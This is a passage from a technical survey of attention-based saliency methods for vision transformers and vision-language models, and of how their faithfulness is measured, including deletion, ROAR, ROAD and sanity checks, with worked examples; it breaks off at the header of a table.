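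Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats the adjusted weights as the capacities of pipes and computes the largest amount that could flow from each input token to the classification token. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe. In the example, both patches get 0.2 + 0.35 + 0.05 = 0.60, so attention flow does not separate them. It is also much slower, because its computing time grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, so Chefer and colleagues left it out of their experiments.

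Rollout became a common choice for images, and Dosovitskiy and colleagues used it for the maps in their original paper. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* describes it as closer to the transformer's routing of information than gradient-based methods are. However, neither rollout nor last-layer attention uses the class scores, so both are class-agnostic and do not explain a particular score. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, each gives the same map for either label.

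### Gradient-weighted attention

To make a map class-specific, researchers multiply each attention weight by the gradient of the chosen class score with respect to that weight, then set negative products to zero. Grad-CAM also uses gradients of the class score, but takes them with respect to the cells of feature maps. Suppose a head gives patch 1 a weight of 0.7 and patch 2 a weight of 0.1. For "cat", the gradients are 0.5 and −1, which gives 0.35 for patch 1 and 0 for patch 2. For "dog", the gradients are −0.2 and 4, which gives 0 and 0.4, so the same attention weights highlight patch 1 for "cat" and patch 2 for "dog".

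Grad-SAM, by Barkan and colleagues, averages such products over all heads and layers. This averaging does not trace how tokens mix from one layer to the next, which rollout tries to do. *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers* (Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke, 2025) uses Grad-SAM as the starting point for its own explanations.

The relevance method that Chefer and colleagues introduced in 2020 combines gradients with rollout's multiplication, but replaces the attention weights with relevance scores:

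1. Give the chosen class a relevance of 1 and every other class 0.
2. Work backwards through the network, dividing the relevance at each step among the inputs according to their contributions. Extra normalisation keeps the total constant at residual connections and matrix multiplications. Every attention weight receives a relevance score, R.
3. Multiply R by the gradient for the same attention weight, set negative products to zero and average over the heads.
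4. Add the identity matrix, multiply the layers' matrices together and read the classification token's row.

For each layer, the matrix is

Ā = I + mean over heads of max(0, ∇A ⊙ R)

where ∇A holds the gradients and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. Because negative products become zero before the averaging, a head that counts against the class cannot cancel one that counts for it.

A few months later, the same researchers simplified the method in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2021). They replaced R with the attention weights themselves, which removed the need for special rules for passing relevance through each kind of layer. On a vision transformer, the two versions scored almost equally when the researchers hid parts of the image.

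Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2025), in *There is More to Attention*, object to averaging the heads early because this can hide a strong pattern in one head. Their method, RFEM, multiplies the attention weights across layers separately for each head, keeps only unusually high values and combines the heads at the end. A class-specific version, RFEM-Class, first multiplies the attention weights by their gradients. One problem with keeping the heads separate is that the network mixes their outputs after every layer, so head 3 in one layer may not correspond to head 3 in the layer before.

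| Construction | How it combines layers | Class-specific? |
|---|---|---|
| Last-layer attention | Uses one layer | No |
| Attention rollout | Multiplies them | No |
| Attention flow | Finds the maximum flow | No |
| RFEM | Multiplies them for each head | No |
| Grad-SAM | Averages them | Yes |
| Relevance method (2020) | Multiplies them | Yes |
| Simplified version (2021) | Multiplies them | Yes |
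| RFEM-Class | Multiplies them for each head | Yes |

A map computed from one class's score may still look much like the map for another class. Chefer and colleagues found that older relevance methods, which lack the gradient step, gave nearly the same map for every class.

### Reading a vision-language model

A vision-language model usually has three parts: a vision encoder that turns the image into tokens, a projector that converts these into a form the language model can process, and the language model itself. The language model receives the image tokens followed by the question tokens, and writes its answer one token at a time. Each token can take information only from itself and earlier tokens. The model predicts the start of the answer from the last question token, which can therefore use information from the whole image and question. *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few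 Attention Heads* (2025) uses this token's row of attention weights for each head and layer. To make a map, researchers keep only the weights on image tokens and arrange them in the image grid. For later parts of the answer, they can use the row of the most recently generated token.

*Attention Without Grounding* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) studies chest X-ray answers from MedGemma, a medical model with 256 image tokens in a 16 by 16 grid. It averages the last text token's attention over all heads and over layers 10 to 20, then keeps the top 10% of image tokens. *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)* (2025) instead averages over all layers, after setting the weights on the start-of-sequence token to zero because this token often receives a disproportionate amount of attention.

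A map made from the last question token's attention row can change with the question, but not with the answer being explained. If the question is whether the heart is enlarged, the map is the same whether the researcher wants to explain "yes" or "no". Weighting the attention by the gradient of each answer's score can produce a different map for each answer.

The image tokens' weights also add up to less than 1, because the text tokens receive some of the attention. If the image receives only 5% of the attention, rescaling the map to the full range of colours hides this. If the vision encoder is a transformer, as MedGemma's is, its layers have already mixed information between the patches before the language model receives them. A high weight on one image token may therefore reflect information from elsewhere in the image, as with patch 1 in the worked example.

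Rollout is harder to apply to models where tokens cannot attend to later ones. Abnar and Zuidema warned that it would favour early tokens in such models unless researchers corrected for this. When *AtMan* (2023) tried rollout on a generative model, the maps instead had large artefacts at the last two image patches, which the paper suggests may also come from this restriction on attention.

Object detectors need another starting point. DETR, a transformer-based detector, has a token for each possible object, so Chefer and colleagues' 2021 method uses the row for each detected object to produce a separate map.

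### Choices that change the region

After choosing a construction, a researcher still has to decide which layers to read, how to combine the heads, how to enlarge the grid and where to cut off the region. These decisions don't change the model or its output.

The region can change depending on which layer the attention weights come from. *Layer-Specific Prompt Fusion Discovery via Differentiable Search in Vision Foundation Models* (2026) compares attention from the classification token, averaged over heads, at several layers. In its example, attention is broad at layer 1, begins to concentrate on the animal's head by layer 3, and shifts towards the eye and beak at layer 6. *VisiPruner* (2025) lists the ten image tokens that received the most attention in a vision-language model for the question "What kind of apple is this?" Token 222 ranked first at layers 13 and 14, but tokens 107 and 108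 took first place from layer 15 to layer 22. The list also includes attention sinks, which are tokens that attract a lot of attention but aren't relevant to the question.

Averaging all the layers still favors some of them, because layers with larger weights dominate the average. *CLAIM* (2025) found that the last input token's attention to image tokens was highest in layers 0 and 1, while the heads it identified as combining image and text were mostly in layers 10 to 17.

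Heads within a layer also differ. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that some heads in the early layers spread their attention over most of the image, while others attended only to a small area around each patch. Averaging the heads blends these patterns, while using a single head requires a way to choose it. *When Geometry Aligns* (2026) displays head 0 of its chosen layer partly because that head's maps were compact, concentrated on foreground objects and matched regions that people could interpret. These properties make a map look plausible, but they aren't evidence that the model's output depended on that head.

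*Enhancing Part-Level Point Grounding for Any Open-Source MLLMs* (2026) selects the attention heads that best locate things in an image. This makes sense for finding an object, but those heads may not be the ones that determined the model's answer. *Token-Based Affordance Grounding with Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), which looks for the part of an object that a person would use for an action, reports that relying on one layer or head often fails even for locating things.

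Enlarging the grid adds detail that the attention weights do not contain. Chefer and colleagues use bilinear interpolation, which fills in the pixels between cell centres by blending the values of nearby cells. If two neighbouring cells have values of 0.2 and 0.6, the enlarged map shows 0.4 halfway between their centres, although the model computed no weight for that point. This blending also gives the highlighted region its smooth edges.

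The threshold then determines the size of the region. Suppose ten patches have scores of 0.30, 0.20, 0.12, 0.11, 0.08, 0.06, 0.05, 0.04, 0.02 and 0.02. In their 2020 paper, Chefer and colleagues cut maps at the mean when measuring how well the maps segment objects, which would keep four of these patches. Their 2021 paper uses Otsu's method, which picks the cut that best separates high scores from low ones and would keep two. Ayyar and colleagues cut at the mean plus a chosen number of standard deviations, and one standard deviation would also keep two. Sadanandan and Behzadan cut at the 90th percentile, which would keep only one.

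A percentile cut also hides how concentrated the attention was. If MedGemma spread its attention almost evenly over its 256 image tokens, the cut would still mark about 26 of them, based on tiny differences in weight.

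## How is faithfulness measured, and when do the measurements mislead?

Researchers usually test a saliency map's faithfulness by hiding parts of the image in the order the map ranks them and measuring how the model's output changes. The result depends on both the map and what replaces the hidden parts. Some replacements disturb the model so much that a good map and a random one get almost the same score.

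### Deletion and insertion scores

Petsiuk and colleagues proposed two scores alongside RISE, their random-masking method. For the deletion score, they remove pixels from highest-ranked to lowest and record the model's confidence in the class after each step. The score is the area under the curve of confidence against the fraction of the image removed. If the map ranks the important pixels first, confidence falls early and the area is small, so lower is better. For the insertion score, they start from an empty or blurred image and restore pixels in the same order. A good map makes confidence rise early, so higher is better.

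In an invented example, an image has four patches, A to D, and a network gives the correct class a confidence of 0.90. One map ranks the patches A, B, C, D, and another ranks them in reverse.

| Order of removal | None hidden | 1 hidden | 2 hidden | 3 hidden | All hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| D, C, B, A | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.05 |

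Each step covers a quarter of the image, so its area is 0.25 times the average of the confidence before and after the step. The first map's deletion score is 0.25 × (0.70 + 0.35 + 0.15 + 0.075) = 0.32. The second map's is 0.25 × (0.89 + 0.865 + 0.725 + 0.325) = 0.70.

If both tests use the same filling, the table also gives the insertion scores. Restoring A to an empty image produces the same picture as hiding D, C and B, so the confidence is 0.60. The first map's insertion curve is therefore the lower row read backwards (0.05, 0.60, 0.85, 0.88, 0.90), and its area is 0.70. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) subtracts the area for most-important-first removal from the area for least-important-first removal, which would give 0.70 − 0.32 = 0.38 here.

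Petsiuk and colleagues filled missing pixels differently in the insertion and deletion tests. They started insertion from a blurred image because pixels restored to a plain canvas form a region with sharp edges, and its shape could itself suggest a class, as an oval might suggest a balloon. For deletion, they filled the removed areas with a constant colour because a good classifier can often guess the content of a small blurred area from its surroundings.

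The two scores also favour different kinds of map. Deletion starts with images close to the original, and insertion starts with almost empty ones. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that sharp maps do better on deletion and spread-out maps do better on insertion, where RISE is strong. Suppose a photograph shows two dogs, either of which is enough for the label "dog". A map that ranks one whole dog first does well on insertion, because that dog soon raises the model's confidence, but badly on deletion, because the other dog keeps the confidence high. Nielsen and colleagues found that the two scores gave contradictory results in their experiments and argue that they may not measure the same thing.

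Outputs other than a class score need a different curve. For object detectors, *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020) tracks how similar the model's output on the partly hidden image is to the detection being explained. *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models* (Andres, Martinez-Seras and colleagues, 2024) proposes a version called D-Deletion for scenes with several objects of the same class. Its score combines faithfulness with localisation, so a good score partly reflects localisation.

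*Saliency-R1* (2026) measures the likelihood a vision-language model assigns to its original answer as more of the image is removed. It rescales this likelihood so that a blank image and the full image set the two ends of the scale. The rescaling matters because a model can often produce much of a sentence from the preceding words alone.

### Causal maps

A causal map records how much the output changes when each patch is hidden while the others stay visible. Andres and colleagues describe the usual procedure, in which a window of fixed size slides across the image and blanks whatever lies under it. The researcher has to choose the window's size and how far it moves at each step.

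A rank correlation then compares the causal map with the saliency map. Suppose that hiding A, B, C or D alone lowers the confidence by 0.40, 0.15, 0.05 or 0.02, and that a saliency map ranks the patches A, C, B, D. With n patches and a difference d between each patch's two ranks, the correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

B and C are each off by one rank, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 2) / (4 × 15) = 0.8. Selvaraju and colleagues got their figure of 0.254 for Grad-CAM from this kind of comparison.

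Hiding one patch at a time damages the image less than deletion does, but it misses evidence that appears twice. If a chest X-ray has the same hospital marker in two corners, hiding either one may not change the score. The causal map will then show both as irrelevant, even if the score would fall sharply with both hidden. A saliency map that correctly highlights the markers can therefore have a low correlation with the causal map because the causal map is wrong.

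### A blank patch is unusual input

When a researcher blacks out a patch of an image and the network's confidence falls, the network may have lost evidence it was using. It may also be reacting to the black square itself, which is unlike anything in its training images. Deletion scores and causal maps both treat the whole drop in confidence as the result of lost evidence.

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022), Jain, Salman and colleagues showed how large this effect can be. They blacked out 16 by 16 pixel squares in photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, and recorded the predictions of ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network. As they blacked out more squares, its predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, including maze, crossword puzzle and carton. It misclassified a photograph of a flatworm whether they hid the most important areas, the least important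 areas or random ones. Once they hid a quarter of the image, its predictions generally had little to do with what was still visible.

They then tested whether removal could tell good explanations from bad ones. They used LIME, an attribution method that switches regions of an image on and off and scores each by its effect on the prediction. For each network, they removed the top-ranked regions according to four explanations:

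- the network's own explanation
- the explanation of a network with the same design, trained from a different random start
- the explanation of a network with a different design
- a random ranking

On ResNet-50, all four changed the predictions at about the same rate. A researcher who tested only the network's own explanation would have seen the predictions change quickly and might have called the explanation faithful.

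### Retraining after removal

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, deal with the problem by training networks on the altered images. Their test is called remove and retrain, or ROAR:

1. Train a network and compute a saliency map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the top-ranked share of pixels, such as 30%, with the average colour.
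3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. A lower accuracy counts in favour of the maps.

Replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs reduced the original network's accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a network retrained on such images reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed to classify the images was therefore still there, and the original network failed mainly because they were unlike those it had been trained on.

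Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network) all seemed to work in tests without retraining, but with ROAR's retraining they did no better than a random ranking. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine maps from 15 noisy copies of each image, did far better than random under ROAR.

The test requires training many networks. Hooker and colleagues made 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each, for a total of 2,700. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) needed 120 training runs to compare eight methods at five levels of removal, three times each, and the same comparison was not feasible on ImageNet.

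Nielsen and colleagues also raise the more basic objection that ROAR tests a different network from the one the maps explain. In the earlier hospital marker example, a classifier relies on the marker and largely ignores the lesion. If a researcher hid the marker in every film and retrained, the new classifier could learn to use the lesion and might be just as accurate. ROAR would then give a poor score to a map that had correctly pointed to the marker. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundant evidence can hide a map's quality, and recommend measuring accuracy at several levels of removal to look for sudden drops.

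Hooker and colleagues' own demonstration on artificial data has a similar complication. Each example consists of 16 numbers, of which only four carry information about the label, so they treat a ranking that puts the other 12 first as the worst possible. When numbers were removed in this order, accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it held until the first informative number was removed. They take this as a success for ROAR. But the same random noise runs through all 16 numbers, and a linear model can use the 12 uninformative ones to cancel it. The original model's output therefore probably did depend on them, and if so, the early fall in accuracy partly reflected that dependence. ROAR is good at finding which inputs carry information about the label, but a model may also depend on inputs that carry none.

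### Filling the gap less visibly

Retraining creates another problem, because the new network can learn from the shape of the removed region. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) give the example of classifying images by whether an object is on the left or the right. If a good map marks the object and the researcher blanks it out, the new network can still predict the label from the position of the blank. Accuracy stays high, so the map scores badly despite having marked the right region. To test whether this happens with real images, they used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and trained a network on only the masks, without pixel values. With the masks from one method, it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images.

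Their alternative, remove and debias (ROAD), makes the hole hard to see. It fills each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

missing pixel = 1/6 × (sum of the 4 direct neighbours) + 1/12 × (sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours)

If some neighbours are missing too, ROAD solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little noise so that a network can't detect the filled pixels by their regularity.

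When removed pixels were filled with a constant value, the ranking of eight attribution methods from removing the most important pixels first was unrelated to the ranking from removing the least important first (the rank correlation was −0.01 with retraining and 0.01 without). With the new filling, the correlations rose to 0.61 and 0.58. The rankings with and without retraining also became very similar, so Rong and colleagues dropped the retraining, which cut the running time to less than 1% of ROAR's.

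This filling works because neighbouring pixels are highly correlated, but for the same reason, filling an isolated pixel nearly restores it. Removing the pixels that a map marks therefore loses much less information when they are scattered than when they form a solid block. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, measured such a difference under ROAR, using maps unrelated to any model. On photographs of birds, retrained networks reached 71.0% accuracy when a random half of the pixels was removed, but only 28.2% when a random rectangle covering half the image was removed.

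A researcher can improve a map's faithfulness score by blurring it, which turns scattered dots into blobs. Blurring uses only the map, so it can't add any information about the model, but Song and colleagues found that it improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78 of 81. Grad-CAM's results under ROAR were inconclusive because its coarse maps are already smooth.

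They also constructed a case in which a map scores better when it doesn't depend on the model. Each image has two pixels, and the label always equals the first. One map marks whichever pixel the model and method indicate, which is the second pixel half the time. Another always marks the first pixel, whatever the model does. Removing the first pixel from every image leaves no information about the label, so the map that always marks it scores better.

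Faithfulness scores can also mislead when they are compared between networks. In *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?*, Suwal, Clifford and colleagues (2025) used ROAD on networks from which they had deleted many of the smallest weights. Gradient maps scored best with 20% of the weights deleted. The maps may have become more faithful, but accuracy could also have fallen more steeply because the network copes less well with damaged images. Comparing each network's curve with its own random baseline helps to separate these explanations.

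EvalAttAI, a test by Nielsen and colleagues, adds a faint copy of the saliency map to the image instead of removing pixels, then measures how much accuracy falls. Plain gradients did best, but a gradient is by definition the direction in which a tiny change alters the output fastest, so the test favours gradient maps. It also measures the model's sensitivity to faint changes, which may differ from its dependence on a whole region.

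### Removing a patch from the computation

A convolutional network needs a complete grid of pixels, so a researcher who hides part of an image has to fill the gap with something. A vision transformer works on a set of tokens and can run with fewer of them, so Jain and colleagues dropped the tokens of the hidden patches.

The transformer's results were very different from ResNet-50's. It often kept its original prediction when much of the image was missing, and when the prediction changed, the new class was usually related to the original. The removal test could also distinguish between explanations. The transformer's predictions changed fastest when regions were removed in the order ranked by its own LIME explanation, and next fastest with the explanation for a second transformer of the same design, trained from a different random start. Following ResNet-50's explanation or a random ranking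 had little effect.

Attention masking achieves much the same thing without shortening the list of tokens. In each layer, the researcher sets the hidden patch's score to minus infinity before the softmax, so its attention weight becomes zero and the other weights grow to add up to 1 again. The other tokens then receive no information from the hidden patch. For example, if a token's weights on three patches are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and the second patch is hidden, the weights become 0.4, 0 and 0.6.

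This spares the researcher from inventing pixels, but it works only for transformers and only for whole patches. A network trained only on complete images may also behave differently when given half of one.

### Four replacement strategies on the same breast scans

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, tested how much the choice of replacement affects the evaluation of saliency maps. They used 1,022 MRI scans of single breasts, each labelled as having no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They trained their model on 792 scans, validated it on 114 and tested it on 116. In the model, a vision transformer processes each slice of a scan, and a second transformer combines the slices into three class scores. The model classified 57% of the test scans correctly.

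The study covered seven saliency methods, including five already mentioned: last-layer attention, attention rollout, Grad-SAM, GMAR (in two versions) and Grad-CAM. The other two were gradient attention rollout, which adds class gradients to rollout, and HiResCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM that multiplies gradients and activations cell by cell instead of averaging the gradients first.

Poolpol and colleagues hid patches in four ways. They had scaled the scans so that intensities were measured in standard deviations from the mean, and they set "black" to −10 and "white" to +10, both outside the range of the test scans. The third replacement was the lowest intensity in the same scan, and the fourth was attention masking. They removed patches in steps of 5% and averaged the deletion scores over the three classes. For the five class-specific methods, the scores were as follows, with lower being better:

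| Method | Black | Lowest intensity | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| GMAR (both versions) | 0.355 | 0.376 | 0.369 | 0.412 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black filling, every method scored between 0.346 and 0.358, about the same as a random ranking (0.355). A hospital that tested its heatmaps only this way would conclude that none was worth using. With attention masking, every method scored well below the random ranking, which scored 0.512.

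Poolpol and colleagues attribute the failure to how different the filled scans are from real ones. The scores fit that explanation. If the model gave the same three probabilities to every blackened scan, its confidence averaged over the three classes would be one third, and all the scores in the black column are close to one third.

They also write that fixed-intensity filling in general left the methods close to random, but in their figures this holds for every method only with black filling. White filling clearly separated Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout from random, and the lowest-intensity filling separated all five methods from random. The model coped better with dark areas, perhaps because they are common in MRI scans.

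Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout were the best two methods under all four replacements, but their order changed, and the differences between them were too small to show which was better. With attention masking, they tied over the whole curve, while gradient attention rollout was slightly ahead over the first 30% of patches (0.110 versus 0.117). GMAR's rank is less certain because the paper reports scores of about 0.446 for it elsewhere, on what appears to be the same test.

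### A fair comparison with attention maps

Last-layer attention and attention rollout are class-agnostic, so a deletion test that follows the confidence in one class gives class-specific methods such as Grad-CAM an advantage that has nothing to do with how they read the network. To remove this advantage, Poolpol and colleagues made class-agnostic versions of the gradient methods. They computed a map for each of the three classes, using the absolute size of the gradients, and averaged the maps. These are the deletion scores with attention masking:

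| Method | Class-specific | Class-agnostic |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.336 | 0.475 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.336 | 0.409 |
| HiResCAM | 0.417 | 0.421 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.412 | 0.403 |
| Last-layer attention | – | 0.407 |
| Attention rollout | – | 0.413 |
| Random ranking | 0.512 | 0.512 |

Class-specific Grad-CAM did much better than last-layer attention, but the class-agnostic version did much worse, scoring closer to random than to class-specific Grad-CAM. The ranking also reversed on insertion, where class-specific Grad-CAM scored 0.637, last-layer attention 0.562 and class-agnostic Grad-CAM 0.528.

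The right comparison depends on the question. A radiologist who asks why the model said "malignant" needs a map for that class, so the class-specific score of 0.336 applies. A researcher who asks whether gradients reveal more than attention weights needs to compare maps that have the same information about the class. In that comparison, the gradient methods had hardly any advantage on these scans.

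The size of Grad-CAM's drop may partly depend on how Poolpol and colleagues built the class-agnostic version. Averaging absolute gradients mixes evidence for a class with evidence against it, which seems to have hurt Grad-CAM much more than HiResCAM. The researchers don't claim that their construction is the best possible. They tested only one task and one transformer of moderate accuracy, so the ranking of methods may not carry over to other models.

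### Random and shifted controls

A deletion score means little without a control. On the breast scans, a score of 0.35 is no better than chance when the deleted regions are filled with black, but very good when they are removed by attention masking.

The control should also match the map in shape. Removing solid blocks can do much more damage than removing scattered pixels, so a smooth heatmap may beat a scattered random ranking even if it marks the wrong place. Smoothness probably doesn't explain all of Grad-CAM's lead on the breast scans, because its class-agnostic maps are also coarse and scored much worse.

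Shifting the map is a stricter control than hiding scattered pixels. The researcher slides the whole map across the image, wrapping it around at the edges, and repeats the test. The shifted map has the same values and almost the same shapes as the original, but a different position. Suppose hiding the marked region lowers the model's confidence by 0.50, and hiding shifted copies lowers it by 0.42 on average. Then only 0.08 of the drop depends on where the region is. If hiding scattered pixels lowered the confidence by 0.10, using them as the control would make the map seem much better than it is.

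Comparing a map with a shifted copy can mislead because objects tend to be near the centre of photographs. The shifted copy often lands on background, so even a plain blob in the middle of every image could pass the test. A map from another image can serve as a further control, since it keeps the tendency towards the centre but was not made for the image being tested.

### Randomising the model

Another group of tests changes the network instead of the image. A map meant to show what a trained network uses should change when the network loses what it has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two such tests. In one, they replaced the network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the new maps with the originals. In the other, they shuffled the labels of the training images, trained a network until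 it had memorised the shuffled labels, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

Grad-CAM and plain gradients passed. Guided backpropagation failed, both alone and combined with Grad-CAM, because the maps stayed almost the same however many layers were random. These maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks outlines without using a trained model. Such a map can look convincing because the outlines in a picture usually include those of the main object.

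The result can depend on how the researcher compares the maps. When Adebayo and colleagues randomised many of a model's layers, the integrated gradients map still showed the outline of a bird. The rank correlation with the original map stayed high when they ignored whether values were positive or negative, but fell to zero almost immediately when they included the signs.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, warn against ranking methods by these tests. They found that guided backpropagation, which fails the randomisation test, clearly beat plain gradients and integrated gradients when they hid regions of the image behind a blurred copy. They give two reasons why the tests can disagree:

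- **Noise passes easily.** Two maps of pure random noise have nothing in common, so a method that outputs noise gets an excellent score. Gradient maps are often noisy, which helps them.
- **Randomising the top layers leaves much of the network intact.** If the lower layers don't respond to a stretch of grass, the grass can't affect the output, whatever the upper layers do. A faithful map should leave it blank before and after, and this makes the two maps similar.

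The training task also affects the results. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that guided backpropagation passed the checks when the researchers designed tasks in which the relevant object was known.

A map that doesn't change when the network's weights are randomised can't explain what the network has learned. But a change shows only that the map depends on the weights in some way. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) found that its maps changed a great deal after randomisation and took this as a sign that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". Supporting that conclusion requires a test that removes the regions, because maps of random noise would have changed just as much.

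### Localisation scores and planted evidence

A localisation score compares a saliency map with a region that people have marked. In the pointing game, a map scores a hit if its highest point lies inside a human-drawn box around the object, and the final score is the share of maps that hit. Overlap measures such as the Dice score measure how much two regions overlap. The share of mass inside a mask is the sum of the map's values within the human region divided by the sum of all its values, so a map with 70 of its 100 units on the dog scores 0.70.

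As the hospital marker example showed, these scores measure plausibility, even when a paper presents them as tests of how well a map explains the model. A heatmap that always highlighted the lungs would score well for any classifier, including an untrained one. The scores also depend on the size of the object. If the box covers 60% of the image, a random point counts as a hit 60% of the time.

Localisation can test faithfulness when researchers control which part of an image determines its label. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* uses images that contain several objects, only one of which determines the label. In one version, each image shows a digit and a shape. One network learns to name the digit and another to name the shape, so the correct region differs between the networks although the images are the same. A method that highlights the digit for both networks is wrong about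 at least one of them. The methods tested generally highlighted the object that determined the label, and their maps looked different from those for a random network.

This works only if the network had no other way to find the answer. The researchers have to choose the digit and the shape independently, because if a 7 usually appears with a triangle, a network can name the digit by looking at the triangle. The network must also be accurate on new images, which shows that it learned the rule. Swapping only the digit is a useful further check, since the output should change with it.

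Even then, the planted region shows where the evidence is, but not which part of it the network used. A network may tell a 7 from a 1 by the top stroke alone. A map that marks only this stroke gets a low overlap score because it covers little of the digit, even though all of its mass is inside the mask and it counts as a hit in the pointing game. The share of mass inside the mask and the pointing game are therefore safer measures than overlap for planted evidence.

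## Do attention weights show what an image classifier uses?

A transformer uses its attention weights to compute every output, but the weights don't necessarily measure how much each input affected the result. Researchers first argued over this distinction in 2019, in work on networks that process text.

### The dispute over text

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, mainly tested recurrent networks, which read a text in order and produce a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each word. An attention layer takes a weighted average of the hidden states, and the network computes its output from that average. In one example, a network gave a negative film review a score of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1 and put a high attention weight on the word "waste".

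If such weights explain the output, Jain and Wallace argued, they should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should give a different output. They ran three experiments:

- **Comparison with other measures:** They deleted one word at a time and recorded how much the output changed. On film reviews, the rank correlation between these changes and the attention weights averaged about 0.30, where 1 is perfect agreement. On posts about hockey and baseball, it was 0.14 or lower.
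- **Shuffling:** They shuffled each text's weights among its words 100 times and left the rest of the network alone. For the film review, the median change in output was 0.006.
- **Searching for alternatives:** They looked for weights as different as possible from the originals that moved the output by no more than 0.01. For the film review, they found a set that favoured "was" over "waste" and gave the same score.

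There were exceptions. When a network predicted from hospital notes that a patient had diabetes, changing the weights usually changed the output a great deal, probably because a few words in the notes are enough to identify the disease.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the comparison with other measures convincing but objected to swapping the attention weights. A trained network computes its weights from the text, and the rest of the network has learned to work with them. The search for replacement weights also handled each text separately. The average film review has 179 words, so the search could adjust 179 weights and had to preserve only one output. It is unsurprising that it found alternatives.

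They ran four tests of their own, measuring accuracy by the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1:

- **Equal weights:** They trained networks that had to weight every word equally. On news topics, the score fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, so attention contributed almost nothing there that weights could explain. On the diabetes notes, it fell from 0.775 to 0.706.
- **Different random starts:** They trained eight networks from different random starts. On notes from patients without diabetes, the weights varied so much between networks that the swapped weights looked less remarkable.
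- **Weights as a guide:** They passed the weights to a simpler network that processes each word in isolation. On film reviews, it scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.888 when it learned its own and 0.863 with equal weights.
- **A trained adversary:** They trained a whole new network to match the original's outputs while keeping its attention weights as different as possible. On film reviews, one such network scored 0.905, about the same as the original. Its weights differed from the original's by 0.615 on a measure that cannot exceed 0.69.

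The adversary's results confirmed that very different weights can accompany nearly the same outputs, and Wiegreffe and Pinter wrote that this should make people cautious about looking for one true explanation in attention. But the adversaries' weights usually worked poorly when used to guide the simpler network, which scored only 0.700 with them on film reviews.

Neither result settles whether the original weights were faithful. The guide test shows that they carry information about which words indicate the label, but a network's output might not depend on those words. The adversary is a different network, and it may have learned to store the information from "waste" in the hidden state for "was". A high weight on "was" would then correctly show which hidden state the adversary used, but would be misleading about which word the information came from.

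Jain and Wallace suspected the same kind of mixing in their own networks. A recurrent network's hidden state at one word can contain information from the whole text, so it may matter little which hidden states get the most weight. They also tested a network that processes each word separately before the attention layer. On film reviews, the correlation between attention weights and gradients was about 0.65 in this network, up from about 0.37 in the recurrent one.

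### What carries over to images

*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out that the dispute mostly concerned simple text classifiers with a single attention layer. Alternative weights may also be easier to find for some tasks than for others. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried and failed to train adversaries that produced different weights for question answering and for judging whether one sentence follows from another.

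A vision transformer has many attention layers, with residual connections that carry information past each of them. Changing the weights in one layer changes the tokens that all later layers receive, so we can infer little about images from the numerical results of the text experiments. The explanation for those results applies much better to images. A vision transformer also mixes information between positions, so a high weight on a token does not show that the patch at that position mattered.

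### High attention, negative contribution

Attention weights can mislead even when there is no mixing. In an invented example, a network has one attention layer and no residual connection. The classification token takes a share αⱼ of each patch's value vⱼ. The network then multiplies the result by a learned list of numbers for each class, w, to get the class score:

score = Σⱼ αⱼ (w · vⱼ)

A photograph has three patches, which show a collar, a pointed ear and some grass. The network computes scores for "fox" and "dog":

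| Patch | Attention weight | w · v for "fox" | Contribution to "fox" | w · v for "dog" | Contribution to "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
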